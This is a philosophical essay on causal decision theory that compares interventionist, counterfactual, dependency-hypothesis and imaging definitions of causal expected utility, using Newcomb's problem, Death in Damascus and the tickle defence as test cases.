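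The description is plausible in some situations. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, imagines a girl called Moriah who wants to dye her skin yellow for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so yellowish skin is evidence of fatigue. But it would be silly for Moriah to worry about fatigue when deciding whether to use the dye. Her wish to look like a zombie has nothing to do with her iron levels, so the dye sets the colour of her skin independently of its usual cause.

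Pearl goes further and holds that agents should always regard their choices as interventions. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) also develops the proposal that CDT is a theory about interventions, and applies it to agents who have crystal balls or can travel in time. Stern reports that Hitchcock also sees a practical benefit in drawing a causal model, because it makes us state our assumptions and our question about a decision problem before we argue over the answer.

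In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern points out that the causal Markov condition does not guarantee that I is independent of everything upstream when the agent already has evidence about something downstream of her choice. His *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* illustrates the principle with food poisoning. A diner who eats lunch and dinner at different restaurants has no reason to connect the hygiene of one with that of the other. Once she falls ill, however, learning that lunch was safe gives her reason to suspect dinner. Similarly, if an agent somehow knew that she was going to take one box, learning that she had intervened to do so would make it less likely that her disposition was responsible.

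Conditioning on an intervention also creates a problem for agents who are unsure of the chances. Suppose an agent is certain that her intervention and some good outcome have no causal connection, but she is unsure how likely each one is. She gives equal probability to two hypotheses. On H1, each has a 90% chance, independently of the other, and on H2, each has an independent 10% chance. She therefore gives the outcome a 50% chance. But intervening would be evidence for H1 and would raise its probability to 90%, so the probability of the outcome given that she intervenes is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If she conditions on her intervention, she will intervene to get good news about something she does not affect, which is what causal decision theorists originally objected to.

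Stern's *interventionist decision theory* is designed to prevent this. The agent lists the causal hypotheses she takes seriously, each of which consists of a graph and a set of chances. She evaluates her act as an intervention under each hypothesis separately, and then takes an average:

U(a) = Σ P(K) × V(do(A = a), K), summing over the hypotheses K.

The weights P(K) are the same for every act. In the example, H1 and H2 each keep a probability of 50%, and the outcome has a 50% chance whether or not she intervenes.

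### A disposition that fixes the act

In the version of Newcomb's problem at the start of this section, T is the only cause of A. The predictor makes mistakes because he sometimes misjudges people's dispositions, not because people sometimes act against them. So there is no error term on the act and, in the technical sense, no possible intervention on it. Wolfgang Schwarz makes this objection in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (2017), and adds that the agent still has a real choice to make. An agent whose acts had no sufficient causes would have a strong kind of free will. Many philosophers think such free will is impossible, and hardly anyone attributes it to robots, which also face decisions. A decision theory should therefore also apply to agents who lack it.

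Adding an error term does not necessarily help. Schwarz supposes that random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles occasionally make her take one box when she was disposed to take both. These fluctuations are independent of her disposition and they set her act, so they count as interventions. But she does not control them, and they do not respond to what she believes or wants. It would be strange for her to evaluate one-boxing by asking what to expect if a random fluctuation made her do it.

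Stern accepts much of the premise but reaches a different conclusion. In one of his examples, a predictor is right 95% of the time and is wrong only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The agent does not control the air pressure, so Stern thinks she should be certain that she is not intervening. She still has a decision to make, but it cannot make her an exception to the predictor's record, so he thinks she should take one box, as EDT recommends. By this reasoning, she should also take one box in the disposition model.

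An agent may be unsure whether she is intervening. Stern considers a rule that averages the values from intervening and from conditioning, weighted by her confidence that she is intervening. Under this rule, if the predictor is right 95% of the time, she should take both boxes only if her confidence is above 899/900, or about 99.9%. He rejects the rule because it does not distinguish between the ways she might fail to intervene. Moriah might suspect that an obsession with Halloween is driving her choice but be sure that her iron levels are not. The rule would still make her worry about fatigue. In his final version, the agent evaluates her *intention* to act and considers only the causes she thinks it might have.

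In the smoking lesion case, this version has the unwelcome result that an agent has some reason not to smoke if she thinks the lesion might influence her intentions. Stern accepts this, although he acknowledges that nearly everyone disagrees. He suggests that people regard their own decisions as interventions by default and only notice other possibilities when something draws attention to them. That may be true, but a causal decision theorist could just as naturally conclude that interventions are the wrong foundation for the theory. Whether the agent should smoke does not seem to depend on whether she can rule out a genetic influence on her intentions.

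Schwarz draws roughly that conclusion. He would keep Stern's list of causal hypotheses and drop the do-operator. In Newcomb's problem there would be one hypothesis on which the box is certainly full and another on which it is certainly empty. Under each hypothesis, the agent conditions on her act in the ordinary way:

- One box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
- Both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

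These are the same figures that surgery gave. Conditioning on the act introduces no error here because the hypothesis already specifies the contents of the box, so the act cannot be evidence about them. Schwarz observes that the result is essentially the version of CDT that Lewis and Brian Skyrms had already proposed, with causal models serving as *dependency hypotheses*. A dependency hypothesis is a complete statement of how the things the agent cares about depend on her present acts.

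Stern had anticipated the complaint that theories of this kind are simpler than his because they need one step instead of two. He answered that interventionist decision theory uses a method of causal modelling that has worked well elsewhere, and that it lets an agent reason with a few variables instead of a complete description of the world. The second advantage does not seem to require interventions, since Schwarz's hypotheses can also be limited to a few variables. But the do-operator is redundant only if the agent divides her hypotheses finely enough. If she has a single hypothesis, on which the prediction has a 99% chance of matching her disposition, then conditioning on one-boxing makes a full box 99% likely, and she needs the do-operator to get CDT's answer.

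Schwarz's alternative also has a problem in the model he uses against the interventionists. Each of his hypotheses specifies what is in the box, because the contents are no longer a matter of chance when the agent decides. Her disposition is not a matter of chance by then either. But a hypothesis that specified her disposition would also specify her act, so the other act would have probability zero and she could not condition on it. The hypotheses therefore have to specify the contents of the box and leave her disposition open. If the predictor is perfect, the problem remains even then, because a full box rules out taking both boxes.

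She could avoid the problem by using the rules of the game, under which taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 if the opaque box is full, whether or not that ever happens. But then she would be performing surgery, because she would be applying the rule for the winnings to a combination of act and contents that the rest of the model excludes.

### Whether surgery treats a choice as uncaused

Schwarz's objection succeeds against the view that every choice is an intervention in the technical sense, but it does not affect the four-step calculation, which has no error term. Even though T fixes A, the agent has everything the calculation requires: a probability for each disposition, the chance of a full box given each disposition, and a payoff for each combination of act and contents. In a note to his paper on exotic choice, Stern acknowledges that one can treat do(A = a) as a special kind of supposition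 rather than as an event on which the agent conditions. An agent who supposes an act in this way does not have to believe that her choice is uncaused. Similarly, the person with the potassium deficiency can work out what would happen if she skipped a banana without believing that her craving is uncaused.

Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* shows that in causal models without cycles, the probabilities after an intervention are also *imaging* probabilities, which we get by moving each possible world's probability to the most similar world in which the agent does the supposed act. It also shows that these are conditional probabilities of a certain kind. They cannot be conditional on the act alone, since the chance of a full box given one-boxing is 99%, while the chance after an intervention is 50%. If we can get the same probabilities without mentioning interventions, using them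 does not commit us to any interventions.

The calculation assumes that the rest of the model would work as before if the act were different. In Newcomb's problem, this means that the predictor would judge a given disposition just as well whatever the agent went on to do. This assumption is about the effects of the act and is compatible with the act having any number of causes.

But Meek and Glymour's reconciliation fails if surgery is only a way of computing effects. In the disposition model, a follower of CDT and a follower of EDT can agree that no intervention occurs, that the disposition is the only cause of the act, and that 99% of those who take one box find it full. They will still disagree about whether to weight the dispositions by P(T) or by P(T | A), and they could not settle this by learning more about what causes choices.

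## Rival definitions of causal expected utility, and the argument that the name is wrong

Most of the standard definitions of causal expected utility use neither graphs nor interventions. Armendt counted four versions of CDT, one each by Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, Lewis, and Sobel, and thought them very much alike in spirit but different in ways that matter philosophically. James Joyce added another in 1999. The five versions differ on what the agent should hold fixed when she supposes an act. Some never mention causation, which is one reason philosophers have questioned the theory's name.

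### Counterfactual conditionals

A *counterfactual conditional* has the form "if I did A, then O would happen", written A □→ O. In 1972 Robert Stalnaker suggested in a letter to Lewis that the probabilities of such conditionals should replace conditional probabilities in the formula for expected utility. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed the idea:

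U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × u(O), summing over the possible outcomes O.

The weight P(A □→ O) is the probability that the conditional is true. On Stalnaker's account, the conditional is true if O happens in the nearest possible world in which the agent does A, where "nearest" means most similar to the actual world.

Suppose the agent facing Newcomb's boxes thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. The counterfactual "if she took one box, she would get $1,000,000" is true if the box is already full, so it has a probability of 50%. One-boxing is therefore worth $500,000. Taking both boxes would get her $1,001,000 if the opaque box is full and $1,000 if it is empty, which averages $501,000.

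These figures depend on how she understands the conditionals. Gallow imagines someone who has taken both boxes in front of a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. Many people can find a true reading of "if you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and you would be rich", and also of "if you had taken one box, it would still have been empty". Gibbard and Harper need the second reading, because the first backtracks.

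The formula also requires a fact about what each act would lead to. Gallow's example is a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If the agent declines, nobody tosses the coin, and perhaps there is no fact about how it would have landed. Then neither "she would lose $99" nor "she would lose $100" is true. If she is sure of this, she gives both a probability of zero, so the formula gives this terrible bet a value of zero, the same as declining it.

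### Dependency hypotheses and factors outside the agent's control

Lewis's definition avoids this problem. He has the agent divide her probability among dependency hypotheses, which concern what depends causally on her acts:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K), summing over the hypotheses K.

V is the value that EDT's formula gives, so within each hypothesis the agent conditions on her act, as she does in Schwarz's version.

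For the two boxes, equally weighted hypotheses about the contents give the same values as Gibbard and Harper's counterfactuals. For the coin, Lewis needs only one hypothesis, that heads would have a 50% chance if she took the bet. The bet is then worth 0.5 × (−$99) + 0.5 × (−$100) = −$99.50, which is the correct value. Lewis needs only facts about what the *chances* would be. According to Gallow, Lewis thought that the dependency hypotheses were exactly the combinations of counterfactuals about chances, one for each act, but he was less confident of this than of the formula.

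Skyrms approached the matter from the other side and described what the agent *cannot* influence. His hypotheses, written k here, specify as fully as possible the factors that are outside her influence and causally relevant to the outcome. C stands for the factors she may influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his formula as:

U(A) = Σ P(k) × [Σ P(C | k and A) × u(C, k, A)], summing over C inside the brackets and over k outside them.

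In Newcomb's problem, k represents whether the box is full, and the figures are the same as Lewis's. Skyrms wanted to avoid counterfactuals because he found them ambiguous, but he was willing to accept Gibbard and Harper's theory, and Lewis's extension of it to chances, if he could stipulate that the counterfactuals hold fixed whatever the agent cannot influence.

Skyrms's hypotheses may contain more detail than Lewis's, but this usually makes no difference to an act's expected utility. If we divide the hypothesis that the box is full into two, according to whether the predictor wrote his notes in blue or black ink, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 either way, so the two new terms add up to the old one. Gallow proves a general version of this result, assuming that each hypothesis, together with an act, determines the chances of everything that might follow, and that the agent's probabilities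 agree with those chances.

### Imaging

Collins (1996), in *Supposition and Choice*, compares conditioning with imaging, using a picture from Bas van Fraassen. The agent spreads mud over a table whose points are possible worlds, with deeper mud on more probable worlds. To condition on an act, she wipes the mud off every world where she doesn't do it and treats what remains as the new total. To image on the act, she instead slides the mud from each of those worlds to the nearest worlds where she does it.

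The table shows both methods applied to one-boxing. In the original probabilities, the agent is equally likely to take one box or both, and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

| Act and contents | Original | Conditioning | Imaging, keeping the contents | Imaging, keeping the predictor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| One box, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
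| Both boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two imaging columns use different standards of similarity. On one standard, the nearest world has the same amount in the box, so the probability of "both boxes, empty" moves to "one box, empty", and one-boxing is worth $500,000. On the other, the predictor is right or wrong just as before, so the same probability moves to "one box, full". One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. These are EDT's figures, although the agent has not conditioned on anything, so imaging gives CDT's recommendation only with a suitable standard of similarity.

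Joyce used imaging because he doubted that there are always facts even about what the chances would be. Suppose you had one more child than you ever actually will. What is the chance that she would grow up to be a dentist? Joyce thought that the question had no answer. His definition lets the agent divide a world's probability among several others:

P_A(w) = Σ P(v) × I(v, A, w), summing over the worlds v;

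U(A) = Σ P_A(w) × u(w), summing over the worlds w.

Here I(v, A, w) is the fraction of v's probability that moves to w when the agent supposes A. Joyce called P_A a "causal probability function", but preferred to interpret it as the agent's view of how likely things would be if she did A. Gallow points out that Joyce also allowed others to define P_A using dependency hypotheses, so that people with different theories of causation could use the same decision theory.

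*Letters from Long Ago* (Rabinowicz 2009) shows that Lewis's formula has this structure too. Each world's probability moves to the worlds where the agent does A and the same dependency hypothesis is true, in proportion to how probable those worlds already were. Sobel's theory, as Rabinowicz presents it, uses chances instead of these proportions, so I(v, A, w) is the chance, determined by the facts in v, that w would come about if the agent did A.

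Lewis and Sobel can therefore disagree about an agent who thinks she has foreknowledge of a chance process. Suppose she can take a sure $60 or set off a process that she knows has a 50% chance of paying $100. On a hunch, she is 80% confident that the process will pay if she sets it off. On Lewis's formula, she conditions on her act within the dependency hypothesis, so the hunch counts and the process is worth $80. On Sobel's formula, the process is worth $50, so she should take the $60. Lewis had no firm view about such cases and thought them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

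### Counting only causal consequences

In some papers, Sobel went further and put causation into the conditional itself, which gives his definition the strongest claim to being strictly causal. Wolfgang Schwarz reports in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* that Sobel's conditional "if A, then B" is true exactly when either B is already the case and would remain so if the agent did A, or B is not the case but would come about as a causal consequence of A.

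The restriction helps in an example that Schwarz takes from Cian Dorr. Frank has devoted his life to defending a deterministic theory of physics, and the theory is true. He would like to give $1,000 to charity, though he is fairly sure that he won't. Suppose that when we imagine him acting differently, we should hold the past fixed and allow a small violation of the actual laws. Then if Frank gave the money, his theory would be false, and he would have devoted his life to a mistake. His having done so depends counterfactually on the donation, but the donation would not cause it. Combined with this account of counterfactuals, Gibbard and Harper's formula implies that Frank should keep his money. If we count only causal consequences, the effect on his life's work is no longer a reason against giving.

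The restriction also excludes things that ought to count. Suppose Frank wants to speak the truth for its own sake. Whether he speaks the truth depends on what he says, but the truth of a statement is not a causal consequence of making it. If the formula counts only outcomes that his words would cause, his wish has no bearing on what he should say.

The restriction is harder to apply to Sobel's own formula, which uses whole worlds rather than separate outcomes. A world includes everything that happened before the act, and it would be odd to call all of that a consequence of the act. If no merely possible world counts as a consequence, the only conditional that passes Sobel's test is the one linking the act the agent actually does to the actual world. An act's score is then the sum of P(w) × u(w) over the worlds in which the agent does it, which is not an average.

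Suppose she is choosing between 50 cents and a dollar, and thinks there is a 10% chance she will take the dollar. The dollar scores 0.1 × $1.00 = $0.10, and the 50 cents scores 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.45. The formula recommends the smaller sum because she expects to take it.

Schwarz doubts that Sobel meant anything so strange, but thinks the restriction fails on any interpretation. If it excludes no worlds, Sobel's theory is the same as Gibbard and Harper's. If it excludes some, the weights add up to less than one and pull the expected utility of the act towards zero. An agent who cares only about doing A, and assigns utility 1 to every world in which she does it, would give A an expected utility below 1. This seems to me a decisive objection to the formula as written, though not to the version with chances, whose weights always add up to one.

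### Collins on updating and supposing

Collins has a more general objection to the word "causal", which he calls a misnomer in his title. He points out that EDT and CDT can share a definition:

Value of A = Σ P*(w) × u(w), summing over the worlds w in which the agent does A.

P* is her probability function after she has revised it to accommodate A. The formula gives EDT if she revises by conditioning and CDT if she revises by imaging. According to Collins, the two sides disagree only about which method of revision to use.

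He explains the two methods by their purposes, using a distinction from Skyrms. Conditioning is for *updating*, or changing one's beliefs in response to what one has learned, and imaging is for *supposing*. An agent comparing her options has not yet learned which she will take, so it is natural to say that she is supposing.

On the usual account, the theory is causal because of its link to counterfactuals. Imaging on A gives a world the same probability as the counterfactual "if A were true, that world would be actual", and many philosophers use counterfactuals to analyse causation. Collins thinks this is "the wrong way to look at things", because we can describe supposition and its role in choice without first saying anything about causes.

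His evidence that we need both kinds of revision comes from a different debate, about whether wanting something could be the same as believing that it would be good. For simplicity, suppose that every world is either good (value 1) or bad (value 0). If an agent's desire for A is the same as her belief that A would be good, then the value of A must equal the probability of G, the proposition that A would be good.

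Lewis proved that this equation cannot hold in general if value is calculated by conditioning. The equation implies that the probability of G given A equals the probability of G, whatever the agent learns. But if she learns only that at least one of A and G is true, G becomes more probable while the probability of G given A stays the same. The equation can therefore hold only if she is already certain about some of these matters or indifferent about what happens.

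The proof does not apply to imaging. Let G be true in exactly those worlds whose nearest A-world is good. Imaging on A moves each world's probability to its nearest A-world, so the probability that ends up on good worlds is the probability that started on G-worlds. The value of A is therefore the probability of G. Collins concludes that a decision theory based on supposing allows some desires to be beliefs about objective value. Philosophers call this view of desire *anti-Humean*, and he suggests that CDT deserves that label at least as much as "causal".

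Collins is right that his formula does not mention causation. But the last column of the table above shows that the distinction between updating and supposing is not enough to define CDT. An agent who images while keeping the predictor's accuracy fixed is supposing, yet she takes one box. FDT also evaluates acts by supposition.

Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* adds the missing condition. If an agent is certain that a state is causally independent of her acts, then imaging on an act must leave the probability of that state unchanged. This condition excludes the last column of the table, but it mentions causation. Collins could answer that he means similarity in the sense of Lewis and Stalnaker, which might be definable without mentioning causes. Even then, the standard of similarity would have to treat the contents of the box as beyond the agent's influence.

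Collins's complaint is different from the charge that CDT ignores the causes of a choice. *Causal Decision Theory is false* makes that charge, arguing that CDT considers only an act's effects and so, in one constructed case, recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose. If this is correct, the theory's name is accurate, and it gives bad advice because it is causal in the standard sense. Collins argues that the name is misleading, which could be true even if the advice is good. He also does not say that an agent who supposes an act must set aside its causes. Whether she does depends on which worlds she regards as nearest.

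### Hedden's proposal and Gallow's reply

Hedden's proposal to rename the theory "counterfactual decision theory" rests on cases in which what an act causes differs from what depends on it. In one case, you want a window broken and see that someone has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw a rock too, yours will deflect the first one and break the window instead. A broken window has a utility of 10 for you, and the effort of throwing has a utility of −1.

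- Counting only what your act would cause: throwing scores 10 − 1 = 9, and doing nothing scores 0.
- Counting everything that would happen: throwing scores 9, and doing nothing scores 10.

You clearly should not bother to throw. Gallow reports Hedden's argument that every existing version of CDT gives this verdict, but that in doing so they all depart from the idea that a good act is one likely to *cause* good results. Hedden thinks we should base decisions on counterfactuals and name the theory after them.

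Gallow accepts the verdict about the window but denies that it makes the theory less causal. He distinguishes two causal relations. *Token causation* relates particular events, as when your throw causes the window to break. *Causal influence* relates whether or how one thing happens to whether or how another does. If you throw, you cause the window to break and are to blame for it. But the window will break anyway, so whether you throw has no influence on whether it breaks, and you have no control over that. Gallow holds that "causal" in the theory's name refers to influence, and notes that Christopher Hitchcock reached the same conclusion in 2013.

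On this reading, the common slogan that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects is slightly inaccurate. *Overdetermination in Causal Decision Theory*, for example, describes CDT as recommending acts that tend to cause valuable outcomes, and presents cases like Hedden's as a possible problem for it. Gallow concedes that Lewis and Skyrms sometimes wrote this way too, but finds that they usually wrote about influence and control. Gibbard and Harper also seem to have had influence in mind. According to Schwarz, they counted B as a causal consequence of A if B would happen if the agent did A and would not happen if she did some alternative. By this test, the broken window is not a consequence of your throw.

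Hedden's next case concerns the value of the act itself. You can go for a walk before dinner or sit at home, and your choice doesn't affect whether dessert is cake or jello. You care about the walk and the dessert equally, so a walk followed by cake is worth 4, either one alone is worth 2, and sitting at home followed by jello is worth 0. A walk does not cause itself, so a theory that counted only effects would ignore its value. If cake and jello are equally likely, both options would score 1.

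Gallow answers that Lewis's formula assigns values to *combinations* of act and hypothesis. The walk scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and sitting at home scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. The same answer works for Frank, who wishes to speak the truth, because he can value making a statement partly for its truth. CDT has always counted an act's intrinsic value in this way, although describing the theory only in terms of effects leaves that value out.

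Hedden also has an objection from determinism, which depends on whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise. Apart from that, the disagreement about what agents should do is small. Hedden prefers Gibbard and Harper's formula. If there are no facts about what would happen, one of his alternatives is the imaging theory of Sobel and Joyce, and he describes his objection to Joyce as merely terminological. The main difference Gallow finds is that Lewis and Skyrms rely on facts about what the chances would be even when there are no facts about what would happen, and Hedden doubts that such facts about chances exist.

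I think Gallow has the better case for keeping the name, because "counterfactual" does not distinguish CDT from rival theories. Two copies of the same program may both accept "if I cooperated, the other copy would cooperate too". An agent who acts on that counterfactual will cooperate, but under CDT she should defect. To get that result, we have to specify a *causal* counterfactual, which Gallow defines as one that holds fixed everything except the act and what it influences.

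That definition presupposes the idea of influence, so it cannot also explain it. Lewis hoped to explain causal dependence through counterfactuals, so he needed an independent way to say which counterfactuals are the right ones. The founders agreed that an agent should ignore goods she cannot influence, and Gallow suggests that they chose the word "causal" partly so that people with different analyses of influence could accept the theory.

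### The definitions compared

The Sobel row describes the version restricted to causal consequences. Without the restriction, his theory belongs with Joyce's.

| Definition | What the agent holds fixed | Does it mention causation? | What it says about the causes of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbard and Harper | Whatever would be the same if she did the act | No, but the counterfactuals need a causal reading | Nothing directly; they stay as they were unless the counterfactuals backtrack |
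| Lewis | The probability of each dependency hypothesis | Yes, in the definition of a dependency hypothesis | Nothing directly; they can be evidence about which hypothesis is true |
| Skyrms | The probability of each full description of the relevant factors outside her influence | Yes, in "influence" and "causally relevant" | If they are relevant and outside her influence, they are among the factors she holds fixed |
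| Joyce | Whatever imaging leaves unchanged | Not in the formula | Nothing directly; the standard of similarity decides whether they change |
| Sobel | Existing facts that would remain if she did the act | Yes, in "causal consequence" | A difference in them cannot count, because the act would not cause it |

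## What causal decision theory does with evidence about the causes of a choice

Under CDT, an agent may base her probabilities for the states on anything she knows about the causes of her decision, including her habits and how she has chosen before. The only restriction is that if her choice doesn't affect a state, she must give that state the same probability under every option. CDT therefore doesn't ignore the causes of a decision, contrary to what the critic who wanted to call it "acausal" said.

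Let q be her credence, before she chooses, that she will take one box in Newcomb's problem. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the chance that the opaque box is full is 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q), or 0.98q + 0.01. CDT then gives:

- U(one box) = $980,000q + $10,000
- U(both boxes) = $980,000q + $11,000

An agent who has always one-boxed in such games might put q at 0.8, which makes one-boxing worth $794,000 and two-boxing worth $795,000. An agent who knows she is a convinced two-boxer might put q at 0.2, which makes them worth $206,000 and $207,000. Evidence about the causes of an agent's choice can therefore change both values greatly, but two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more.

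CDT calculates the difference in expected utility between options A and B as Σ P(S) × [u(A, S) − u(B, S)]. The probabilities of the states therefore affect the comparison only if the difference in utility varies from state to state, and here it does not. The critic wanted supposing one-boxing to make a full box more likely, which amounts to setting q to 1 for one-boxing and to 0 for two-boxing.

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) argues against doing that. Mary faces a clear box containing $1 and an opaque box containing $10 or nothing, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. EDT values taking only the opaque box at $9 and taking both at $2. Mary types her choice into a computer, then sees what is in the boxes before anyone acts on her instruction. She doesn't completely trust her memory of what she typed. Whatever she sees, EDT now values taking both boxes at $1 more than taking only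 the opaque one, and she could have predicted this when she typed "one box". A follower of CDT cannot foresee such a reversal, because seeing the contents changes only her credences in the states, and her present credences are already an average of the ones she expects to have later. One-boxers may not find this very troubling, since Mary's regret is over only $1 and she will probably see $10 in the opaque box.

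### Death in Damascus

Evidence about one's own choice can reverse CDT's advice in a problem that Gibbard and Harper adapted from a story. Death is due to meet a man at midnight. The man is in Damascus and can stay there or travel to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city he will choose and will be waiting there. The man knows all this.

Suppose the prediction is 99% accurate for either city, and let q now be the man's credence that he will be in Damascus. The chance that Death is in Damascus is 0.98q + 0.01, as it was for the full box. His chances of survival are:

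- In Aleppo: 0.98q + 0.01
- In Damascus: 0.99 − 0.98q

If he is 90% sure that he will stay, his chance of survival is 89.2% in Aleppo and 10.8% in Damascus, so CDT recommends Aleppo. If he takes the advice and becomes 90% sure that he will go, the figures are reversed and CDT recommends Damascus. The two chances are equal only at q = 0.5. A theory that discarded evidence about his choice could not change its advice in this way. EDT's advice doesn't change, because his chance of survival conditional on choosing either city is 1%.

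### Deliberation that feeds on itself

Brian Skyrms developed a model of deliberation in which an agent evaluates her options, revises her credences about what she will do, and evaluates the options again. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains how Joyce applies the model to this problem. If the man regards himself as a follower of CDT and finds that Aleppo looks better, he should become more confident that he will go there. That is evidence about where Death is, and his first evaluation did not take it into account, so he should revise his credences and evaluate the options again. He must become more confident that he will choose whichever option looks better, but not certain of it at once, or he would swing between the two cities for ever.

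The table uses a simple rule of this kind. After each evaluation, he shifts his credence towards the better city by a quarter of the difference between the survival chances.

| Evaluation | Credence in Damascus | Survival in Aleppo | Survival in Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Fourth | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
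| In the limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses a version with a perfect predictor in which survival is worth $1,000 and the journey to Aleppo costs $1. Staying is then worth $1,000 × (1 − q) and leaving is worth $1,000 × q − $1. These are equal at q = 0.5005. He ends up slightly more confident that he will stay than that he will leave, which makes Aleppo safer by just enough to offset the $1 cost of the journey.

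In Newcomb's problem, the same process drives q towards 0, because taking both boxes looks better at every stage. The agent ends up expecting about $11,000 from two-boxing, the same value EDT gives it. She has corrected her forecast of her winnings by deliberating, but CDT still recommends two-boxing.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what the man in Damascus should do once his credences settle. Joyce thinks he may go to either city. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Arntzenius thinks that CDT then determines only what the man should believe, not which act is rational. Arntzenius also holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce denies that such regret counts against an option. Joyce's position seems more useful to someone who must choose a city, though it gives him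 no reason to prefer either one.

Tossing a coin gives the man an even chance of survival if Death cannot predict how it will land. If Death can predict the coin too, the man dies every time in the version with a perfect predictor, and in nearly half of the cases he has also paid a dollar to go to Aleppo. FDT recommends staying and keeping the dollar. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that the mixed decisions proposed by Arntzenius and Wallace often depend on an incorrect calculation of expected utility, and tentatively defends Joyce's alternative.

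In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1988) points out that CDT does not itself require an agent to watch herself deliberate. He discusses a problem from Eells and Harper in which a very accurate predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose option C.

| Option | Predictor forecast C | Predictor forecast "not C" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

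Under CDT, an agent who gives a probability of 0.6 to the predictor having forecast C should choose A, which has an expected utility of 3.4, compared with 2.4 for B and 3.2 for C. But choosing A would be strong evidence that the predictor forecast "not C", in which case B would have been better. B is the only option that would still look best to the agent if she knew she had chosen it, so Eells and Harper think that B is correct and that CDT needs a supplement.

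Armendt answers that A is the correct choice for an agent with those credences. If she learns something from her own deliberation before she acts, she should use it, and CDT specifies how. Whether she has learned it is a separate question. This is a fair defence of the formula, but it would be hard to excuse an agent who didn't bother to get the extra evidence when she could do so without giving anything up.

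### Levi's objection to predicting one's own choice

These calculations assume that a deliberating agent has a credence about what she will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent who is still making up her mind has no such credence. He therefore rejected both EDT, which divides by the probability of the act, and Joyce's version of CDT, which allows acts to have probabilities.

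If Levi is right, q does not exist, and the critic's charge becomes more plausible. Giving the agent credences about her disposition instead would not help. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that she is disposed to one-box, and knows that people always act on their dispositions, she must also think there is a 50% chance that she will one-box.

Joyce's main answer is that CDT allows an agent to assign probabilities to her own acts but does not require it. She needs to judge how likely it is that the box would be full if she took it, and she can do that without judging how likely she is to take it. She may also predict her own acts, as she may predict anything else.

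Part of the case against such predictions concerns betting. One common method measures a person's credence by the odds at which she will take either side of a bet. But someone choosing between tea and coffee who stands to win $100 if she has tea will probably have tea. The encyclopedia compares the bet to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. The effect gives reason to distrust the measurement, but it does not show that she had no credence before anyone offered her the bet.

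Joyce grants that an agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to her earlier evidence, since her decision provides new evidence. A man who has just decided to leave Damascus can believe that he is leaving, even if he has spent every previous night there. That belief is still evidence about where Death is waiting.

Some causal decision theorists recommend something like what the critic described. Hitchcock wrote in 1996 that an agent should pretend that her act is free of causal influence. But the calculations above don't require an agent to pretend this, and the man in Damascus would lose relevant evidence if pretending led him to forget what he knew about himself.

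### The tickle defence

The reply about cravings in the smoking lesion case is a simple form of the *tickle defence* of EDT, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. The "tickle" is something the agent can notice in herself, such as an urge to smoke, that already gives her the evidence her act would otherwise have provided. The argument applies to Newcomb's problem as follows.

1. The common cause of the choice and the prediction works through the agent's beliefs and desires.
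2. A rational agent knows what she believes and desires. Call this knowledge R.
3. Given R, her choice tells her nothing more about the prediction, so P(full | one box and R) = P(full | both boxes and R).
4. EDT therefore uses the same chance of a full box for both options, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead.

If this works in general, EDT recommends the same choices as CDT without referring to causation. Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires and still need advice. Paul Horwich added that an agent might know them but not know how they produce her choice. Her choice would then still give her evidence about that mechanism, which the predictor might have examined. Eells responded with a version of the argument in which the agent learns from her own deliberation as it proceeds. Simon Huttegger has recently elaborated this approach, but notes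 that EDT and CDT may still recommend different choices if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than she does. That is a natural way to imagine Newcomb's predictor.

Armendt gives a counterexample, from Bas van Fraassen, in which self-knowledge doesn't help. Psychological twins play a prisoner's dilemma but sometimes fail to carry out their choices. Each may choose to defect and then cooperate by accident, and the accidents tend to happen to both at once. Suppose a player is sure that both will choose to defect, and that if either slips, the other does too. Then she cooperates only when the other player does. With the payoffs used earlier for the two programs, EDT values cooperating at $1,000,000 and defecting at $1,000. Knowing her motives cannot remove the correlation between the players' actions, because the slips do not come from her motives.

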